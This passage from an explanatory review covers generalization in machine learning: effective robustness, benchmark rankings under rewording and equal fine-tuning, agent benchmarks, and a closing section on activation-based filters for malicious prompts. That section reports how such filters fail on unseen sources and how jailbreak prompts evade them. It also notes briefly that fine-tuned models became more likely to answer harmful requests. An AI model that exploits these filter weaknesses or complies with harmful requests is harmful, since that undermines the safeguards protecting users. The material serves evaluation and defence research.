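Chu and colleagues gave both methods equal computation but did not match their ID scores. On the card game with images, supervised fine-tuning also had a lower ID score than reinforcement learning, so part of the OOD gap there may reflect lower general ability. Lower ability can't explain the fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, which put the model far below its starting point. The methods also overlapped, because reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning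 failed without that earlier fine-tuning.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the failure to training prompts that never changed. The study repeated the card experiment and added a box-pushing puzzle. In one test, the prompt instructed the model to use new names for the moves, but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Supervised models scored almost as well as on the ID test, so they were evidently ignoring the new instructions.

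When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training, the models followed unseen instructions much better and kept their ID accuracy. Adding worked reasoning also helped with harder puzzles, and the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the worked reasoning came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, which weakens the case for supervised fine-tuning alone. The case is also weaker because varied instructions make the OOD test more like the training data, much as drawings in CLIP's training data do for tests on drawings.

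The length of training can also change the result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores rose, but scores on several other tests barely improved or fell. After eight passes, a model with 14 billion weights had gone from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a programming test and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on a science test. Weaker models gained less or got worse, and poor solutions in the training data lowered many scores. The trained models also became more likely to answer harmful requests. The tests outside mathematics measure transfer to other tasks, so they are not OOD tests of the same task.

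A robot-control study comes closest to comparing reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal ID scores. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports that the two methods were about equal in the training setting, and that reinforcement learning was 42.6 per cent better with unseen objects and tables. But a follow-up, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the original study's average success rates as about 94 per cent ID and 75 per cent OOD for reinforcement learning, and 78 and 55 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. A baseline with a slope of 0.6 on the logit scale would pass through both results, in which case neither method would have a higher ρ. Reinforcement learning also had the higher ID score in the chart-reading experiments of *BigCharts-R1* (2025).

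These comparisons show that supervised fine-tuning on narrow data can badly damage OOD performance. They don't establish that reinforcement learning gives higher effective robustness in general. To test that, researchers would have to fit a baseline or compare model checkpoints with the same ID score.

### High ρ at low accuracy

A high ρ does not directly help someone who needs correct answers if another model has higher OOD accuracy. In the question-answering study, the best in-context model had a higher ρ than the best fully fine-tuned model, but it scored about the same OOD and more than ten points lower on SQuAD. On ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP had a ρ of +5.8 and an accuracy of 70.5 per cent, while the fully fine-tuned version had no effective robustness but an accuracy of 76.8 per cent.

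Making a model worse can also raise its ρ, as the earlier example of a sabotaged model showed. Andreassen and colleagues describe a similar mixture of a good model and a bad one. If an ordinary model guessed at random on half of all images, its ImageNet accuracy might fall from 90 to about 45 per cent, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 would rise from zero to +7.4, higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

Unlike this mixture, zero-shot CLIP is still valuable, because it correctly classifies images that more accurate models get wrong. Weight averaging used that difference to raise OOD accuracy above the fine-tuned model's. Combining the mixture with the original model would gain nothing, because random guesses add almost no correct answers.

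## Language models, agents and safety filters on unfamiliar tests

Developers of language models keep much of the training data secret, so outsiders often can't identify any test as clearly ID. Without accuracy on an ID test, they can't calculate effective robustness.

A high score on a public benchmark is also hard to interpret. The training data may have included the questions and answers. The model may have practiced the task's format during training, for instance on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Or the model may be good at language and reasoning in general. The table shows, in simplified form, what should happen to the score under each explanation when researchers change the test.

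| Reason for the high score | New questions, same format | Same skill, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Falls | Falls |
| Practice in the format | About the same | Falls |
| General ability | About the same | About the same |

Small differences in format may change the order of models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own model rankings with those of HELM, a public collection of test results. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where a model had to write a label exactly as it appeared in the answer key. HELM's prompts contained solved examples, which show the required format, and the new prompts did not. This is weak evidence on its own because only three models appeared in both sets of results.

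### Rewritten test questions

GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the strongest models of the time lost little accuracy. GSM1k tests a natural shift, but writing new problems by hand is slow, so researchers also test synthetic shifts by using software to alter existing problems.

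Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, examined the effect of question wording. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They then tested 34 models on 1,000 random mixtures of the original and reworded questions.

Most models did worse on the mixtures than on the original wording. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models lost accuracy, five changed little and one improved. The published averages over all models and benchmarks imply that accuracy fell from about 59 to 54 per cent, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

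To measure changes in order, Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of models. (It has nothing to do with relative robustness, which shares the symbol.) If C pairs have the same order on both tests and D pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so roughly 95 per cent or more of the pairs kept their order. The models' average accuracies ranged widely, from 24 to 87 per cent, which makes a stable order easier to achieve.

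Leaked questions could explain the lower scores, since a model that has memorised a question may not answer a paraphrase of it correctly. More models tended to lose accuracy on the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak, but the correlation was weak and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also be less clear than the originals. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases only automatically and say they need further validation.

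In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in mathematics problems but kept the solution steps. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. A language model turned each problem into a formula. Software then checked that the formula gave the original answer, calculated the new answer, and discarded problems whose text no longer matched the formula.

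Barker and colleagues report that three models lost between 12.16 and 25.82 points on altered GSM8K problems, but at most 3.4 points on altered problems from two simpler collections, MAWPS and MultiArith. They measured these losses from 100 per cent because they altered only problems that one of the models, GPT-OSS, had answered correctly. The other two models had not necessarily solved them all, so their reported losses may include problems they would have got wrong anyway. The table instead compares each model's accuracy on the altered problems with its ordinary accuracy.

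| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, altered (%) | MAWPS, original (%) | MAWPS, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 94.3 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.4 | 74.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |

This comparison is also imperfect because the selected problems are easier than average. Changing the numbers alone is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's apparent eight-point gain on MAWPS. The selection should have raised the GSM8K scores too, but all three fell. The models therefore probably lost accuracy on GSM8K, unless many altered problems contain faults that the automatic checks missed. Retesting each model on the original versions of the same problems would give a fairer estimate of the loss.

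The three models ranked in the same order on all three collections. Three models give only three pairs to compare, so this result adds little to the paraphrase study's evidence about rankings.

### The same practice for every model

Rewritten questions can expose memorised answers, but they don't remove the advantage of a model that has practised the format. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, therefore gave every model the same practice by fine-tuning it on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They call this "train before test".

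They compared 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion weights, on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark for five passes through the data at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated τ for every pair of benchmarks.

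| Rankings compared | τ, models as released | τ, after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order. After training, this rose to 88 per cent, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Without the training, benchmarks that supposedly test the same skill did not agree especially well, as the results for mathematics show.

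The initial disagreement is typical of public results. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median Spearman correlation among 17 benchmarks is 0.73. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings. If scores follow bell curves, τ values of 0.52 and 0.76 correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.71 and 0.92. Rankings can be less stable when the second test is closer to practical use. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between a commonsense benchmark and a downstream task.

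The agreement after training might only show that fine-tuning makes models behave alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted articles and posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen because they were all released earlier. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, ranked similarly on this text before fine-tuning and on the benchmarks afterwards (average τ = 0.78). Fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models τ was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores but makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

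A single factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86 per cent after, and it correlated with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Scores on different benchmarks may therefore agree partly because the models varied so widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and they probably agree less for models of similar size.

The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers don't give. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

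### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced the separate training set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model writes 32 answers to each test question, and training reinforces those that match the most common answer. This stage doesn't use the answer key.

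The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model, the reinforcement-learning method took 6.6 times as much computation as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. It was also less sensitive to the choice of training data. On MATH500, a test of 500 harder problems, one model's accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on which data Wang and Heckel used for supervised fine-tuning, but by less than one point when they changed the single solved example used in the reinforcement-learning method.

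Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could also inflate the scores. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

They then compared base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of one base model with 7 billion weights scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. This gap almost vanished after every model had gone through the two stages. For a smaller model from the Llama family, the gap on MATH500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8, mainly because the base model's score rose from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent.

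Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. A base model whose score soon rises from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent was almost certainly having trouble with the format. But the second stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which also gave some of the fine-tuned versions their lead, so the experiment can't fully separate learning a format from learning to reason. It does show that base models can catch up quickly, although versions trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

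Rewarding the most common answer can also reinforce a mistake that many answers share. When Wang and Heckel tried the second stage without the solved example on a test of clinical diagnosis, the model ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time, with an accuracy of 25 per cent. They also consider the method unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness.

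### Equal preparation and effective robustness

Train before test and effective robustness both correct for differences between models that distort comparisons. Train before test gives the models further training so that their preparation is similar. Effective robustness is a model's actual OOD score minus the OOD score its ID accuracy predicts, so it can be calculated without changing the model.

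Train before test and effective robustness can favour different models. Suppose model P scores 70 per cent on a benchmark as released and model Q scores 60, but after the same fine-tuning P scores 76 and Q scores 82. Train before test ranks Q higher. On a second test, from an unfamiliar source, a baseline fitted to ordinary models predicts 62 per cent for the released version of P and 51 for that of Q. If P actually scores 64 and Q scores 50, effective robustness, ρ, is +2 for P and −1 for Q, which ranks P higher. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on similar questions should choose Q, while one that will use the model unchanged on the unfamiliar source should choose P.

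Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions makes the benchmark ID for every model. The resulting agreement between rankings is therefore closer to the ImageNot result, in which image networks kept their ranking after retraining on new data, than to a test of trained models on an unfamiliar source. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's effective robustness, as it did for CLIP on ImageNetV2. A high rank after equal fine-tuning is no evidence that the original model performs well on an unfamiliar task.

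Equal preparation could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the benchmark. It proves that current benchmarks create games without a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. If the organisers fine-tune every model before testing, under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by underlying quality.

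### Accuracy and consistent answers

Some researchers doubt that robustness to wording needs separate measurement. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report that a model's performance on a task explains 92.4 per cent of the variance in its consistency. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each example appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, added random text or different solved examples in the prompt. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 outputs were equivalent.

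A model that is always right must also be consistent, provided that each question has one right answer. Just below perfect accuracy, much less follows. If a is the average accuracy over the 24 versions, the share of examples that the model gets right in every version must be at least

1 − 24(1 − a).

This minimum is 28 per cent at 97 per cent accuracy and zero below about 95.8 per cent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues instead assume, for comparison, that the model makes errors independently in each version. The chance of 24 right answers is then a²⁴, where a is the accuracy. That is about 38 per cent at 96 per cent accuracy and less than 1 per cent at 80. On the film reviews, the models were 95 to 97 per cent accurate and gave consistent answers on 81 to 94 per cent of examples, far more than expected if errors were independent.

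It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent, however, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share e of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is e + (1 − e)/4, and its consistency is almost exactly e, since 24 random guesses almost never all agree. If e is 0.6, accuracy is 70 per cent and consistency is 60 per cent. If e is 0.9, they are 92.5 and 90 per cent. Such models would all lie on a straight line, and accuracy would explain almost all the variance in consistency. A figure of 92.4 per cent is therefore unsurprising, though not logically necessary.

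Wrong answers can also be consistent. Accuracy and consistency correlated at −0.51 among the models with up to 15 billion weights that Lunardi and colleagues tested, and at +0.79 among larger models. Six of the small models had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24 per cent, which suggests that they were perfectly consistent because they chose the same option number every time.

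The 92.4 per cent also comes from combining easy and hard datasets, and a trend across such a wide range can hide large differences in consistency between models with similar accuracy on one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two versions of GPT-OSS were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78 per cent of examples and the smaller on only 56 per cent.

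Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, and that models are ready for use on tasks they have mastered. Their results support using accuracy as a rough guide to which tasks have stable answers. But even on the film reviews, models changed their answers on between 6 and 19 per cent of the examples. The study covers only light changes to the prompt, so its conclusions may not extend to different kinds of question or to deliberate attempts to mislead a model.

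### Uneven scores within a benchmark

A benchmark average can also mislead people whose questions resemble only part of the benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divide a benchmark into k groups of similar questions and measure how evenly a model performs across them. Let w_i be the share of questions in group i, a_i the model's accuracy on the group, μ its overall accuracy and b a scaling constant. Each group gets a weight p_i proportional to

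w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²),

with the weights adjusted to add up to 1. The measure, which they call Harmony, is

H = −(1/ln k) · Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

Harmony is close to 1 when many similarly sized groups of questions have accuracies near the average, and lower when one group dominates. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed similar questions from benchmarks with low Harmony to balance them better. This significantly changed many models' scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, while scores on BoolQ remained fairly stable. A model's score on a medical benchmark may thus depend considerably on the mix of questions.

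Harmony can be high even when accuracy differs greatly between groups. If a benchmark has two equally large groups of questions and a model gets every question right in one and none in the other, both accuracies are equally far from the average, so both groups have the same weight and H is 1. Reporting the accuracy for each group avoids this problem.

### Agents on other benchmarks

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine. Its results depend on the tools and surrounding software as well as the model, so a new setting can differ from the test in more ways. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bandel and colleagues compared rankings across six dissimilar agent benchmarks in a 2026 project called Exgentic and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. Bandel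 and colleagues concluded that current agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly.

The correlations alone can't establish this, because the six benchmarks may require different skills. An industrial maintenance competition with 149 teams comes closer to testing one task under a shift. Patel and colleagues compare the teams' order on its public leaderboard with their order in a hidden evaluation. For the 20 teams ranked in planning, the Spearman correlation was 0.69, although scores fell by an average of 11.3 points. For the 13 teams ranked in carrying out plans, it was −0.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.64 to +0.45. This interval excludes close agreement but includes both moderately positive and clearly negative correlations. The public planning order is also less informative because the scores took only eight different values,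 leaving many teams tied.

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their results predict performance elsewhere. For example, a researcher might rank agents on tasks about cooling equipment and then check whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps. Patel and colleagues cite the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues as a case where a mild shift changed the rankings, but almost every pair of models in that replication kept its order.

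Tests that resemble each other can rank models similarly. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests models on visual tasks that an agent might face. Its rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.67 with those of three general tests of reasoning about images, charts and science. Across 12 models, the ranking on its spatial-planning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with the ranking on an interactive test of physical tasks. The spatial-planning questions are therefore a better guide than a general benchmark for choosing an agent for such tasks, though the evidence comes from a single pair of tests matched by subject.

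Within one benchmark, the order of agents is also easier to predict than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines whether a subset of tasks can replace the full set on eight agent benchmarks. With the best selection methods, τ was at least 0.80 under all five evaluation procedures, so at least about 90 per cent of pairs of agents were ranked in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores became much less accurate. A company can therefore use a short test to choose between two agents, but it shouldn't rely on that test to estimate how often the chosen agent will fail.

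Testing an agent with only the tools it needs may also make the task easier than it is in practice. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that offers the tools for all its domains at once, so an agent can choose an irrelevant one.

### Filters for malicious prompts

Many companies use filters to detect malicious prompts before a language model acts on them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether such filters work on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47 per cent of the prompts were malicious. Each filter was a simple classifier that used a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

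Fomin measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score from the filter than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Suppose two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The malicious prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

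The ordinary test used new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. A filter built on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, had an AUC of 0.997 on this test. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, training the filter on all the datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912. For pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the filter put about 9 per cent in the wrong order, compared with 0.3 per cent in the ordinary test.

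Filters built on three other language models showed the same problem. The middle column of the table gives cross-validation results. Cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains a filter on four of them and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
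| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Fomin gives the differences as 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for Qwen-3.5-2B imply 16.9. The order of the filters also changed, with the Llama filter moving from last place to second. The four cross-validation results are too close to 1 to be a sound basis for ranking the filters.

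The best classifier also depended on the language model. On missing datasets, a classifier that used raw activations did better with Llama than one that used more interpretable features extracted from them, while the reverse was true with Gemma.

The likely cause is that a filter can learn to recognise the source of a prompt. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. For example, all the emails in a collection from the company Enron are harmless, and a filter may learn to treat an email format as evidence that a prompt is harmless. Using the extracted features, a separate classifier could identify the source dataset of 96.6 per cent of prompts. But the loss also occurred on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where it averaged 12.5 points.

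The filter wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the Enron test emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4 per cent when Fomin left the whole collection out. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but a company that expected one false alarm in 125 emails could get more than one in six.

The pooled AUC may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because it combines scores from separately trained filters. In the example with four prompts, suppose one filter gave its malicious prompt 0.9 and its harmless one 0.6, while another gave 0.4 and 0.1. Each filter ranks its own two prompts correctly, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second filter's malicious prompt scores below the first filter's harmless one. Datasets with only one kind of prompt have no AUC of their own, so their scores have to be pooled. The falls in accuracy of 1 to 25 points on individual datasets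 don't depend on pooling.

Seven standard remedies did little to help. They included giving some examples more weight in training and removing the directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on missing datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. This resembles the DomainBed results for images, where specialised methods hardly improved on ordinary training. Removing the dataset directions did the most harm, probably because the filter needs some of the same information to recognise malicious prompts. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets, and the AUC hardly changed, so it is unproven that such features cause the loss.

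No filter was best for every kind of prompt. LlamaGuard, an existing filter, detected 97.4 per cent of openly harmful requests, compared with 64.7 per cent for Fomin's Llama-based filter at a similar rate of false alarms. But Fomin's filter detected about twice as many of the prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. A company should therefore compare filters on the kinds of prompt it expects, leaving whole sources out of the training data. This comparison still does not measure how well a filter works against attackers who adapt to it.

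The same design would suit reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They too learn from a limited number of collections, so they could do well on held-back examples from those collections by recognising the source.

Tests of how often language models themselves give unsafe answers also rank some models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The three models whose ranks changed most had all been fine-tuned for finance or medicine, and one of them moved across nine of the 13 places. The middle of the ranking was the least stable, so a single safety benchmark may identify a clearly unsafe model but is a poor way to choose between two average ones.
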